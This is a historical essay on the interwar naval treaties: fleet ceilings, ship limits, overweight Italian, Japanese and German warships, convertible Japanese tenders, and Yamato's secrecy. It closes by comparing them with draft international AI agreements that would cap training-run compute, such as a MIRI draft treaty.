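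The typhoon damage to *Mogami* and *Mikuma* is better evidence against the fleet ceiling, because the navy had chosen 8,500 tons to fit as many ships as possible under it and had welded the hulls to save weight. But no treaty required the navy to give ships of that size fifteen guns and a speed of 37 knots. The navy did not finish strengthening its ships until the end of 1938.

### Whether the ceilings stopped the race in heavy cruisers

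The three countries with ceilings largely stopped building heavy cruisers. Britain and Japan already had their full quotas of fifteen and twelve ships built or under construction, and neither began another while the treaty was in force. The United States had 23 built, begun or authorised, so it had to give up five. It built the other eighteen, beginning the last, *Wichita*, in October 1935.

France and Italy had the same limit on each ship but no fleet ceiling. By the end of 1930, each had built, begun or authorised seven heavy cruisers, and neither added an eighth. France's next large group of cruisers, the La Galissonnière class, had 6-inch guns and displaced 7,600 tons. Since these two navies stopped without a ceiling, the ceilings can't be the only reason the other three stopped. The Depression had cut every government's revenue, and France and Italy were also starting to spend on battleships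 again.

The ceiling clearly mattered for Japan, which had already designed a successor to its last heavy cruisers and abandoned it because of the treaty. The evidence that it mattered for the United States is also fairly strong, since Congress had authorised the five extra ships only a year earlier, though it might not have paid for them during the Depression.

The ceilings did less to stop competition in large cruisers generally. *Mogami*, *Brooklyn* and *Southampton* were about as big as heavy cruisers and nearly as powerful. Japan also resumed competing in 8-inch-gun cruisers once the treaty had expired. It rearmed the four Mogamis with 8-inch guns. According to NavWeaps, it also completed two Tone-class ships with 8-inch guns after designing them for the Mogamis' original 6.1-inch guns. These six ships brought Japan's total to eighteen heavy cruisers, the number the treaty had allowed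 the United States.

### Resentment in the Japanese navy

In London, Japan demanded 70 percent of American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in smaller warships overall, and about 78,000 tons of submarines. It got almost exactly the overall ratio it wanted. It was allowed the same submarine tonnage as the United States and Britain, but this was a third less than it had demanded. The heavy cruiser ratio was the most sensitive point, because Japan had already accepted 60 percent for battleships in 1922.

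Admiral Kanji Kato, the chief of the Naval General Staff, led the opposition. He had also opposed the battleship ratio when a different Admiral Kato accepted it at Washington. He and his supporters claimed that the government had no right to settle the size of the fleet over the objections of the naval staff, which advised the emperor directly. Kato resigned in June 1930, and the government went on to ratify the treaty. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, who died of his wounds the following year.

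Many American naval officers disliked the treaty too, since they thought its ratios left their country too weak. Yet it gave the United States more room to grow than Britain or Japan. In 1930 the Americans still had many cruisers to build, whereas Japan had already filled its heavy cruiser quota. If Congress paid for the full allowance, Japan would therefore fall further behind the United States, even if both countries kept to the treaty. Congress did not do so for the first few years, but Japanese officers could not count on that continuing. Officers who wanted Japan to be free of the ratios gained influence over the navy in the early 1930s, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

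## Overweight ships, false declarations and convertible ships

The naval treaties forbade only some of what writers often count as cheating. Writers apply the word to overweight Italian cruisers, to Japanese support ships that became aircraft carriers, and to *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built. Japan began *Yamato* in November 1937, after its notice of December 1934 had freed it from the naval limits at the end of 1936.

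Italy broke the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers by building the Zara class well above it. Japan declared a false figure for *Mogami*, although the ship's planned weight was within the limit for a single ship. Japan also built tenders, which supply and maintain submarines or seaplanes, that it could convert into carriers in wartime. Building them was mostly lawful, whatever the intention. *Yamato* was entirely lawful because Japan had given the required notice to end the treaty and was no longer bound by any limit.

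A navy that broke a ship limit usually also declared a false figure, since the true one would have revealed the violation. The exception was the US Navy, which was fairly open about *Lexington*'s extra weight and claimed that the treaty permitted it.

### Declared and actual weights

The table compares declared and actual standard displacement in long tons. The Japanese figures are approximate.

| Ship | Begun | Agreement that bound the country | Declared | Actual | Compared with the ship limit |
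|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pensacola* (United States) | 1926 | Washington, 1922 | 9,100 | 9,100 | 9% under |
| *Myoko* (Japan) | 1924 | Washington, 1922 | 10,000 | about 11,000 | about 10% over |
| *Takao* (Japan) | 1927 | Washington, 1922, then also London, 1930 | 10,000 | about 11,400 | about 14% over |
| *Zara* and sisters (Italy) | 1929–31 | Washington, 1922 | 10,000 | 11,300–11,700 | 13–17% over |
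| *Littorio* (Italy) | 1934 | Washington, 1922, until the end of 1936 | 35,000 | 40,700–41,400 | 16–18% over |
| *Bismarck* (Germany) | 1936 | Anglo-German agreement, 1935 | 35,000 | 41,000–42,600 | 17–22% over |

The range for the Zara class reflects differences between the four ships, with *Fiume* the lightest and *Gorizia* the heaviest. Navypedia puts the excess at about 1,500 tons. Some lists give *Littorio*'s displacement as 41,377 long tons, but that figure is probably in metric tons, which would make it about 40,700 long tons. According to the technical history at NavWeaps, *Bismarck* was already 7,600 tons over the limit at one point in her design, while other references put the finished ship at about 41,000 long tons.

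Estimates differ most for Japan. Jon Hoffman, a US Marine officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, writes that Japan understated the weight of its new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, two to three times the excess the table gives for *Myoko* and *Takao*. He may be counting weight added later, since rebuilding brought the Myoko and Takao classes to around 13,000 tons, and much of that work came after the treaties expired.

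Even the smaller excesses were valuable to a designer. In 1937, the American admiral Bowen said that new boilers and turbines could save 400 tons in a battleship (U.S. Naval Institute, 1937). The navy could use that weight for another knot and a half of speed, another 14-inch gun or more armour. *Littorio*'s excess was at least fourteen times that weight.

The Washington treaty classed any cruiser of more than 10,000 tons as a capital ship. The overweight *Myoko* was therefore a capital ship that Japan had begun during the building holiday, and Italy should have counted each *Zara* against its battleship ceiling. In practice, everyone went on treating these ships as cruisers.

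### Which excesses were deliberate

Italy's decision to exceed the limit is well documented. The navy wanted a cruiser with eight 8-inch guns, side armour 7.9 inches thick and a speed of 32 knots. The designers soon found that all this would not fit into 10,000 tons. The naval command let them exceed the limit but told them to remove whatever they could.

*Zara*'s designers thinned the belt to 5.9 inches, left out the torpedo tubes, lowered the main deck behind the bow section, and chose lighter engines with two propellers instead of four. The ships of her class were still at least 1,300 tons too heavy, and Italy declared them at 10,000 tons. *Zara* was much better protected than *Trento*, but much of that improvement was possible within the treaty limit, as France showed with *Algérie*.

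The Naval Review's *Italian Heavy Cruisers*, a review of a technical history, notes that Italy's "10,000-ton" cruisers generally exceeded that limit, not just those of one class.

Italy expressly accepted the battleship limit. In the treaty text at ibiblio, it reserved the right to divide its capital ship tonnage as it wished, as long as no single ship exceeded 35,000 tons. According to Regia Marina's *Battleships Littorio or Vittorio Veneto Class*, Italy could build 70,000 tons of new capital ships after 1930. This was exactly enough for *Littorio* and her sister *Vittorio Veneto* at their declared weights. Together they actually weighed more than 80,000 tons, so Italy's false figures hid breaches of both the ship limit and the fleet allowance.

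Japan's case is more mixed. *Myoko* seems to have gained weight by accident and through pressure from the naval staff. By the usual account, the designer, Yuzuru Hiraga, left out torpedo tubes to save weight, and the staff had them added against his advice. The builders were also poor at controlling weight. Japan began *Takao* before finishing any of the Myokos, so the designers of *Takao* could not weigh a completed ship and correct their estimates, as the Americans later did after *Pensacola*.

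The declarations are hard to explain as accidents, though. By the time of the 1930 London conference, Japan had finished ships of the Myoko class and must have known roughly what they weighed. Yet the treaty capped Japan's heavy cruisers at 108,400 tons, exactly the total for four older ships of 7,100 tons and eight of 10,000. At the weights in the table, the eight larger ships would have totalled nearly 90,000 tons rather than 80,000, so almost 10,000 tons of Japan's heavy cruisers did not count toward the ceiling. The excess gained Japan no extra ship, because the treaty also limited it to twelve heavy cruisers.

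*Mogami* was different again. Her planned weight was already above the declared figure, so growth during construction cannot account for the gap.

Hoffman doubts that the extra weight won Japan any battles. He attributes its early victories around Guadalcanal in 1942 to tactics, training and weapons, none of which he thinks depended on the size of the ships. But a heavier cruiser can carry more weapons, and the torpedo tubes were part of what made *Myoko* overweight. He is probably right, though, that an extra thousand tons on some ships had little effect on the war. The three Zaras that fought at the Battle of Cape Matapan in 1941 all sank in one night, two of them after British battleships shelled them. Their extra armour was far too thin to stop battleship shells.

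### What other navies could see

Standard displacement left out fuel, which made a moderate excess hard to detect from outside. *Gorizia* was about 1,700 tons over the limit and could carry roughly 2,300 to 2,400 tons of oil. Her hull was 589 feet long at the waterline and nearly 68 feet wide. If her outline at the waterline filled about 70 percent of a rectangle of that size, the illegal weight would have made her sit about two feet deeper, and a full load of oil about three feet deeper. Someone on the quay could see that she was low in the water, but not whether the extra weight was armour or fuel.

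Declared dimensions were of limited help, since a government that lied about tonnage could lie about draught too. Naval attachés, officers posted to embassies, could visit foreign ports and sometimes shipyards, though the host navy chose what to show them. Analysts could use photographs to count guns and estimate a ship's length, but not to determine armour thickness or engine weight.

A ship's weapons gave the best outward clue that it might be heavier than declared. In January 1935, the newspaper article *Empire's Navy* (Papers Past) reported the British view that Japanese warships had too many guns and too much weight high above the water. It noted that *Tomozuru* had carried about the same weight of armament as a British destroyer three times its size. A ship so heavily armed for its size was heavier than declared, dangerously unstable, or both. *Tomozuru* was unstable, while *Mogami*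 was unstable and also heavier than declared.

False figures could also last a long time. In June 1943, after eighteen months of war with Italy, the US Navy's Division of Naval Intelligence (1943) issued a recognition sheet for the cruiser *Bolzano*. It gave the length to the nearest inch, the range of the guns and the thickness of the armour, but still listed the ship at Italy's declared 10,000 tons, more than six years after the treaty expired. Sailors used such sheets to identify ships, so nobody had much reason to correct the weight.

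### Gorizia at Gibraltar

The best chance to check an Italian cruiser came by accident. *Gorizia* had gone to Spain in July 1936 to evacuate Italian citizens from the civil war, and then to a naval review at Kiel. The night she left Tangier, a stop on the way home, a tank of aviation fuel near the bow exploded. On 25 August she put into the British base at Gibraltar for repairs.

A dry dock exposes the whole hull, so an engineer can measure its shape, read the draught marks on the bow and stern, and work out the ship's weight at any draught. Damage to the bow may also have let the British see parts of the structure that visitors could not normally see. The repairs took until 9 September, which gave the British about two weeks to look at the ship. They concluded that it was well over 10,000 tons.

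Last Stand on Zombie Island, a military history blog, reports that naval staff and dockyard workers quietly passed the finding to their superiors, but Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, never raised it with Rome. Britain made no formal complaint.

Britain likely had several reasons for staying silent. The treaty would expire in four months and provided no court or inspectorate to hear a complaint. *Gorizia* had been in service since 1931, so Italy could hardly make her lighter. Britain was also trying to repair relations with Italy after the League of Nations lifted its sanctions over the invasion of Ethiopia, and wanted Italian cooperation over Spain. A public dispute might have drawn attention to the water that Britain had left out of its own figures for *Nelson* and *Rodney*. Silence did Britain little harm by comparison, since 1,300 to 1,700 extra tons on each of four cruisers did not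 threaten its control of the sea.

The discovery also shows that a ship's excess weight could stay secret even when outsiders knew about the ship. An August 1929 newspaper item, Papers Past's *New Italian Ships*, named *Gorizia* as one of Italy's next 10,000-ton cruisers seven months before work on her began. Seven years later, the British found out that she was heavier only when she was in dry dock.

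### Why Britain accepted Bismarck's figures

The British had evidence about *Bismarck* but misread it. Germany declared a displacement of 35,000 tons, a broad beam and a shallow draught. According to an unsigned article at Weapons and Warfare, British naval constructors took these dimensions as signs that the ship was meant to fight the Soviet Union in the shallow Baltic. The wide hull actually supported several thousand tons of extra weight, and the ship drew about 30 feet even at standard displacement. It was suited to long raids in the Atlantic.

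By early 1937, some officers in Naval Intelligence suspected that Germany was lying. The article gives three reasons why their superiors did not pursue the suspicion: it was unwelcome while the government was trying to appease Hitler, the British preferred to assume that others would play fair, and a larger *Bismarck* would have meant spending more on British ships. The second reason, which rests on national character, is hard to test. The other two are more convincing, because diplomacy and money both gave ministers a motive to prefer the Baltic reading as long as the dimensions seemed to support it.

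Better information would not have been enough in either case. At Gibraltar, Britain knew about the breach and kept quiet, and it had reasons not to look harder at *Bismarck*. A government that confirms a violation has to decide how to respond, and all of Britain's options were expensive or politically awkward.

### Tenders and liners that became carriers

Japan found a larger loophole in the carrier ceiling, one that did not require false tonnage figures. It built submarine tenders with hulls designed to take a hangar and flight deck later. The 1930 treaty did not count these ships as carriers because they were not designed exclusively to carry aircraft.

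Japan began building the submarine tender *Taigei* in April 1933 and completed her in March 1934. While the treaties were still in force, it also began two more submarine tenders, *Tsurugizaki* and *Takasaki*, and two seaplane tenders, *Chitose* and *Chiyoda*. Construction of *Chiyoda* started on 14 December 1936, seventeen days before the treaties expired. She carried 24 floatplanes and had a speed of 28.9 knots, well above the 20-knot maximum for the treaty's support-ship exemption, but no limit bound Japan by the time she entered service in 1938.

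The navy converted all five, as well as several liners. Some of the times below are approximate because sources differ on when the work began.

| Original ship | Type | Name as a carrier | Finished | Time for conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Takasaki* | Submarine tender, incomplete | *Zuiho* | December 1940 | About a year |
| *Tsurugizaki* | Submarine tender | *Shoho* | Around the end of 1941 | About a year |
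| *Taigei* | Submarine tender | *Ryuho* | November 1942 | Just under a year |
| *Chitose* and *Chiyoda* | Seaplane tenders | Unchanged | Around the end of 1943 | About a year each |
| *Kasuga Maru* | Liner, incomplete | *Taiyo* | September 1941 | About four months |
| *Yawata Maru* | Liner | *Unyo* | May 1942 | About six months |
| *Nitta Maru* | Liner | *Chuyo* | November 1942 | About six months |
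| *Kashiwara Maru* and *Izumo Maru* | Liners, incomplete | *Junyo* and *Hiyo* | May and July 1942 | 15 to 18 months |

The tenders took much longer to convert than the navy had hoped. It had expected to convert *Taigei* in about three months, but it also had to replace her unreliable diesel engines with turbines, and an American bomb hit her in dock during the Doolittle raid of April 1942. *Kasuga Maru* was quicker to convert, partly because the navy accepted a less capable carrier. Renamed *Taiyo*, she made only 21 knots and had 23 aircraft ready for use, compared with 26.5 knots and at least 31 aircraft for *Taigei*, which was renamed *Ryuho*.

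Japan began the liners between 1938 and 1940, after the Washington treaty's ban on preparing merchant ships for conversion had expired, so it could design and subsidise them as it liked without evading the treaty.

The five tenders displaced at least 11,000 tons each as carriers, or more than 55,000 tons together. This was about two-thirds of Japan's total carrier limit of 81,000 tons, and over five times the hidden excess on its eight largest heavy cruisers. Every foreign navy could see and count the tenders, but the treaty could not regulate the plan for using them.

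Japan gained less than the tonnage suggests. None of the five ships was a carrier before the treaties expired, and most were not ready when Japan went to war in December 1941. Designing a hull for conversion may not have saved much time. The United States had not designed its cruisers for conversion, but in 1942 it started turning unfinished ones into light carriers, and the first took about a year. Japan's main advantage was that it already had five suitable hulls that had never counted against a ceiling.

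### Hiding a ship's size and hiding a ship

A country bound by the treaties could therefore hide an excess of 10 to 20 percent on a single ship, sometimes for years. But no country in this period is known to have finished a battleship without the others knowing about it. A battleship took about four years to build on one of a small number of very long slipways, and needed guns and armour plate that only a few factories could make. In most countries the legislature also had to approve the money in public.

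There was also a limit to how much size a navy could hide. At his Nuremberg trial, Erich Raeder, who had commanded the German navy, agreed that any expert would have noticed if a ship declared at 10,000 tons had turned out to be 26,000, according to testimony reproduced on the Battleship Bismarck Website. He had an interest in making German deception look impossible, but his point is sound, because a hull that has to float more than twice its declared weight is visibly too big.

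*Yamato* is a test of how far secrecy could extend that limit. She displaced about 64,000 tons by the treaty measure, roughly 80 percent more than the old maximum. Japan hid her behind screens and fences during construction and gave out no figures. Foreign governments still knew that Japan was building new battleships. In February 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked how large they were, and Japan refused to answer. The Americans underestimated the ship's size and guns for much of the war.

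So *Yamato* supports the distinction between hiding a ship's size and hiding its existence, but not the idea that 20 percent is the most a country could conceal. Japan concealed far more after it left the treaties, because it no longer had to declare a tonnage that others could compare with the ship. It also kept *Yamato* away from foreigners, whereas *Gorizia* attended a German naval review and called at foreign ports like any other cruiser in peacetime.

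*Yamato*'s second sister, *Shinano*, shows that even the existence of a large warship could be hidden. Japan began her in 1940 as a battleship and completed her in November 1944 as a carrier of more than 60,000 tons. An American submarine sank her ten days later, and US naval intelligence at first doubted the captain's report because it knew of no such carrier. The rule that a large warship was hard to hide came from peacetime, when Japan normally had American attachés, foreign visitors near the docks and a free press, all of which were gone by then.

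## The 1936 London treaty keeps ship limits and drops fleet ceilings

The Washington treaty and the London treaty of 1930 both ended on 31 December 1936. The five governments met in London in December 1935 to agree on a replacement, but Japan left after five weeks and Italy declined to sign. The treaty that the United States, Britain and France signed on 25 March 1936 limited the size and guns of each ship but not the number of ships or their total tonnage.

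### Japan's demand for a common upper limit

On 29 December 1934, Hirosi Saito, Japan's ambassador in Washington, delivered Japan's notice to end the Washington treaty. In the accompanying note, he wrote that Japan's policy was to end the ratios and abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". Japan had asked the other parties to give notice jointly, but none would. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, US Secretary of State Hull (1934) expressed "genuine regret" but accepted that Japan had the right to leave.

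Japan wanted to replace the ratios with a common upper limit, a single total tonnage that no navy could exceed. Larger navies would scrap ships to meet the limit, and smaller ones could build up to it. Saito said Japan would give up half its navy in return. Half of Japan's battleship ceiling was 157,500 tons. To match that, the United States would have had to cut its own battleship ceiling by 367,500 tons, or 70 percent.

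Davis rejected the plan on behalf of the United States on 15 January 1936, arguing that "Equal armaments do not insure equal security." A country's safety also depended on its army, air force and fortifications, its distance from other powers, and how widely its possessions were scattered. The United States and Britain had commitments in several oceans, while Japan could keep its whole fleet in the western Pacific. An equal Japanese navy would therefore have been the strongest there. Davis proposed instead that every navy make proportional cuts, but these would have preserved the ratios Japan wanted to abolish.

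Japan's delegates walked out the same day. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders took the walkout calmly because they were sure they could win a shipbuilding race.

Britain had already looked for a way to limit numbers without a ratio. In July 1935, the newspaper report *Naval Strength* described a British idea for each government to declare voluntarily what it planned to build over several years, perhaps from 1937 to 1942. Britain later gave up on limiting fleet totals. A telegram in U.S. State Department files records the British view that there was "no prospect whatever" of agreement on them.

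### Smaller ships, a banned range of sizes and advance notice

The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* sets these limits on new ships, to last until the end of 1942:

| Class | Earlier ship limit | 1936 ship limit |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns (16-inch if Japan or Italy did not agree) |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 23,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
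| Cruisers | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 8,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
| Submarines | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns | Unchanged |

Destroyers no longer had their own limit and came under the 8,000-ton cruiser limit, which was far too high to affect them.

The treaty also banned new capital ships of less than 17,500 tons. Since cruisers could not exceed 8,000 tons, this left a range of sizes in which no party could build a gun-armed warship. Alfred Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that without this gap, a country could have built a very large cruiser and called it a small battleship (Hansard, 1937). The Washington treaty had put its dividing line at 10,000 tons, and once the battleship holiday and the fleet ceilings were gone, nothing would have stopped a navy from building just above it.

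The treaty also introduced advance notice of construction. In the first four months of each year, a government had to tell the others how many ships of each class it planned and the calibre of their largest guns. At least four months before laying a keel, it had to send them the ship's displacement, dimensions, engine power, speed and armament. If it made an important change to the design before construction began, it had to report the change and wait another four months. Under the 1930 treaty, navies had reported a new cruiser's details only after starting work on her.

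Governments still supplied their own figures. Geoffrey Mander, a Liberal MP, regretted that the treaty did not provide for inspection of other countries' ships and dockyards. Admiral Roger Keyes replied that naval attachés already did that job, and that he had found it easy as an attaché in four countries.

### Why Britain wanted ship limits without ceilings

Smaller ships would save money. The Ashburton Guardian's *Smaller Cruisers* (1936) reported that the new limit might cut the cost of each British cruiser by £300,000. Hector Bywater, a British naval journalist, estimated that taking 2,000 tons off each cruiser could eventually save £5 million to £6 million. Britain also wanted smaller battleships, but the United States refused to go below 35,000 tons.

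Ship limits also protected the value of Britain's existing ships. The country with the most ships had the most to lose from a new type that outclassed them. Winston Churchill, who disliked most of the naval treaties, welcomed the ban on a range of ship sizes in the 1937 debate. A 15,000-ton ship with 9-inch or 10-inch guns would have outdated every British and American treaty cruiser.

Duff Cooper put more weight on advance notice. He thought suspicion and surprise caused much of the danger between countries, and that a building programme caused less alarm if a government announced it beforehand. Even the treaty's critics mostly welcomed advance notice.

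Time's *Naval Conference* reported that Davis thought only limits on whole fleets were of real use. A. V. Alexander, who had run the British navy when the 1930 treaty was signed, called the new one "mostly paper". He told Parliament that Britain had spent an average of about £55 million a year on its navy from 1923 to 1934 and was now spending £105 million. The combined naval spending of the six main powers had risen from £191 million to £354 million in three years. Alexander partly blamed the loss of the fleet ceilings. But fear of war was pushing up military spending of every kind, so we can't tell from his figures how much the ceilings would have saved.

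### The Anglo-German agreement of 1935

In June 1935, Britain had made a separate agreement with Germany that allowed the German navy up to 35 percent of British tonnage. The peace treaty of 1919 had limited Germany to a small fleet, but Germany was already ignoring it. According to Naval Gazing, Germany laid down the battleship *Gneisenau* before signing the agreement.

The agreement kept a form of fleet ceiling in Europe after the general ceilings expired. This ceiling rose and fell with the size of the British navy, whereas the 1922 ceilings were fixed tonnages. Churchill pointed out that if Britain kept an old 30,000-ton battleship in reserve, Germany could build another 10,500 tons of new ships. Britain therefore had a reason to scrap ships that might still be useful in a war. A declaration attached to a second Anglo-German treaty, signed in July 1937, corrected this flaw.

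The 1937 treaty also applied the new ship limits to Germany, but it let Germany keep its right to five 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns. Britain had just promised to build no more ships of this type before 1943. Churchill warned that the five German ships would be better than any cruiser Britain had or could build. Germany said it meant to build only three, but it started all five and finished three. It also understated the weight of *Bismarck*. Hitler renounced the 1935 agreement in April 1939.

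Britain signed a similar treaty with the Soviet Union on the same day in 1937. Because Japan was not reporting its ships, the Soviet government did not have to report those it built and kept in the Far East. It could also build up to seven cruisers with 7.1-inch guns, since its factories were not equipped to make 6-inch ones. Each new country needed exceptions, even though the treaty no longer limited the size of fleets.

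### The 14-inch limit and the King George V class

The 14-inch limit depended on countries that had not signed the 1936 treaty. If any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept the limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest, it would automatically return to 16 inches.

Britain put the question to Japan on 18 January 1937. Japan first answered that it opposed a limit on ships without a limit on fleets, according to a telegram from Hull (1937). This made sense for the weaker navy, because without fleet ceilings the United States could build as many ships as it could pay for, and a ship limit would have stopped Japan from compensating with more powerful ships. Japan formally refused on 27 March, five days before the deadline, as Eden confirmed in Hansard (1937).

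By then Britain could not change its guns without a long delay, because heavy guns and their mountings took so long to make. *King George V* and *Prince of Wales*, the two battleships of the 1936 programme, were designed for 14-inch guns. According to Navy General Board, the Admiralty hoped to give the next ships 16-inch guns, but it had to order their armament by late 1936, when Japan had still not answered. It therefore ordered three more ships of the same design.

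The United States had more time. It had designed its North Carolina class so that it could replace the planned 14-inch guns with 16-inch ones, and it made the change after Japan refused. Its next class, the South Dakotas, had 16-inch guns from the start, at the same 35,000 tons.

Churchill warned that the five British ships of the King George V class would be "definitely inferior" to foreign ones if other navies could fit 16-inch guns satisfactorily into 35,000 tons. He said that nine 16-inch guns fired nearly 50 percent more weight than nine 14-inch guns. The British ships had ten 14-inch guns, so the difference was about a third.

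The Admiralty answered that a 35,000-ton ship could not carry 16-inch guns without giving up too much protection or speed. Southland Times' *Japan’s Refusal to Limit Guns* (1937) reported that Britain was confident enough in its new 14-inch gun to keep it whatever Japan decided. But the navy's own designers found in 1937 and 1938 that a 35,000-ton ship with 16-inch guns was just possible, with some compromises. The smaller guns had some merit, because the weight saved could go into armour. Still, Britain had pressed for the limit, and its own ships ended up with the smaller guns.

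### Yamato

From 1 January 1937, Japan could lawfully build a battleship of any size. Its navy had begun designing *Yamato* in 1934, which was lawful because the treaties restricted construction but not design. It ordered the ship in March 1937 and laid her keel at the Kure navy yard on 4 November. She had nine 18.1-inch guns, and at about 64,000 tons she was nearly twice the size of a *King George V*.

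The navy screened the ship from view and officially described her guns as 40-centimetre, or just under 16 inches, when their true calibre was 46 centimetres.

Foreign governments had some warning about the guns. A 1936 telegram in the U.S. State Department's files mentions information from the British ambassador that Japan was testing both 16-inch and 18-inch guns, though the Americans could not confirm it. In July 1937, Duff Cooper told Parliament he was fairly sure that Japan was building 16-inch guns but had no information about anything larger. Mander suggested in the same debate that a ship with 18-inch guns would need about 57,000 tons, which was closer to *Yamato*'s real size than the official estimates were. Navy General Board reports that Britain and the United States expected Japan's new battleships to be at least 43,000 tons, about two-thirds of the real figure.

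Japan defended its silence as a matter of security. According to the newspaper report *Navy Strength*, Japanese naval circles argued in 1938 that a country with a weaker fleet needed secrecy. If Japan's rivals had known *Yamato*'s size in 1937, they could have started designing ships to match her while she was still being built.

### How the limit rose to 45,000 tons

The treaty's escalator clause for ships that were too large, Article 25, worked in four steps:

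1. A country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a battleship, carrier or submarine above the limits.
2. Any party that thought it had to respond told the others what it planned to do and why.
3. The parties consulted and tried to keep any departure from the limits as small as possible.
4. Three months after the first notice, every party could exceed the limits for the rest of the treaty's life, unless they had agreed otherwise.

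No party could veto a departure, although Navy General Board describes unanimous agreement as a requirement. The clause also freed all the parties, not just the one that gave notice. Article 26 covered any other change of circumstances that affected a country's security, but it let a party change only its building programme for the current year.

In February 1938, Japan refused to say how large its new battleships were. The United States wanted to respond, but in a telegram of 8 March, the U.S. State Department (1938) objected to using Article 25 because it had "no completely convincing evidence". According to a memorandum by Moffat, a State Department official, Davis also thought the government could not certify that Japan had authorised or built oversized ships. Davis preferred Article 26, but Moffat noted that it applied to annual programmes, while Article 25 would lift the limits on ships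 themselves.

The Americans eventually agreed to use Article 25 and to give Japan's refusal to answer as their reason. The parties treated secrecy as sufficient grounds to act, without proof that any Japanese ship was over the limit. Their suspicion was correct, since Japan had laid down *Yamato* four months earlier.

Talks began on 31 March. The United States had at first wanted no new limit. Britain insisted on one, partly because it had to tell Germany and the Soviet Union what it planned to build. Ernle Chatfield, the professional head of the British navy, also considered the principle of limiting ships very important, according to a telegram in the U.S. State Department's files. His government wanted a limit of about 40,000 tons. The Americans wanted at least 45,000, but a British ship of that size would probably have been more than 110 feet wide, too wide for the navy's docks at home.

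On 30 June, the three countries signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Duff Cooper told Parliament that the new tonnage was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest the parties would accept (Hansard, 1938). Britain announced that it would not exceed 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would do the same. It also signed a matching protocol with Germany on 30 June. Italy joined the main protocol in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

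The new limit was 29 percent higher than the old one and above the true weights of both *Littorio* and *Bismarck*, but *Yamato* still exceeded it by about 19,000 tons. The United States built its Iowa class to the new figure. Britain began two ships of about 40,550 tons, slightly more than it had announced, but never finished them. Britain suspended the treaty when war broke out in September 1939, so the ship limit had lasted less than three years without fleet ceilings.

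### Why the system ended

Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that the treaties weakened the countries that obeyed them, because the limits slowed American and British building even where they left room for more ships. Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that another agreement might soon make it scrap, and the Admiralty found it hard to ask for more carriers while politicians were talking about disarmament. The slow building then gave Japan an opportunity. Costlow cites a Japanese government warning from September 1941 that American naval power would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. He thinks the treaties made the war more likely by leaving the United States behind, though he does not claim that they directly caused it.

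The American building record gives this argument some support. Until 1934 the United States used less than half of its carrier allowance, and much of its new construction came late:

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| June 1933 | President Franklin Roosevelt uses public works money to order 32 warships, including *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* |
| March 1934 | Congress authorises a navy of full treaty strength |
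| October 1937 | The navy begins *North Carolina*, its first new battleship since the Washington treaty |
| May 1938 | Congress raises the authorised tonnage by about 20 percent |
| July 1940 | Congress raises it by about another 70 percent |

But the same record suggests that money and politics held the navy back more than the limits did. Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, concludes that American naval strategists adapted to the treaties far more easily than to neglect by Congress. He thinks the treaties generally made the United States safer, and that disarmament talks fail when the countries are too deeply opposed. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, likewise trace the collapse to politics. The Depression turned Americans inward, and Japanese naval leaders decided American industry mattered little if the government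 would not use it to build ships. Even after Japan walked out in 1936, Roosevelt held back, hoping to draw it into new talks.

Both accounts hold that the United States and Britain rearmed too slowly, and they differ mainly over how far the treaties were to blame. Costlow supports his case by quoting the historian John Maurer, who co-wrote the 2023 article.

The treaties did stop battleship construction, but they stopped it in Japan too. Britain started *King George V* on the first day after the ceilings expired, and the United States started *North Carolina* only eight days before Japan started *Yamato*. The United States also had ample room for carriers under its ceiling and chose not to use it. Costlow may be right that hopes of further disarmament discouraged Congress, but the treaties did not prevent Congress from changing its mind. It authorised a full-strength navy while both treaties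 were in force, nine months before Japan gave notice. Costlow also argues that arms control usually confirms what governments have already decided, which makes it harder to blame the treaties for the governments' restraint.

Fleet ceilings put Japan's lower rank in writing, which gave the treaties' opponents in the Japanese navy a grievance at every conference. The 1936 treaty dropped the ceilings and set the same ship limits for every country, but Japan refused those too. It would accept only equal fleets, and the United States thought equal fleets would leave Japan dominant in the western Pacific, so no combination of fleet ceilings and ship limits could have settled the disagreement.

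## AI agreement drafts that limit chips, training runs or both

Published drafts of an international AI agreement usually limit the size of any one training run. Several would also require governments to register their AI chips, without limiting how many a country may hold. These drafts resemble a naval treaty that limits the size of each ship and requires a list of ships, but doesn't limit the size of the whole fleet.

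One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which gives a treaty text with a commentary on each article. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not yet willing to sign it, but want a text ready in case that changes.

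### The limits on training

The draft caps each training run at a total of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Other runs above 10²² FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Smaller runs | No approval needed |

Developers had already trained models with more computation than the main limit allows. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and better methods let developers get more from the same computation. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

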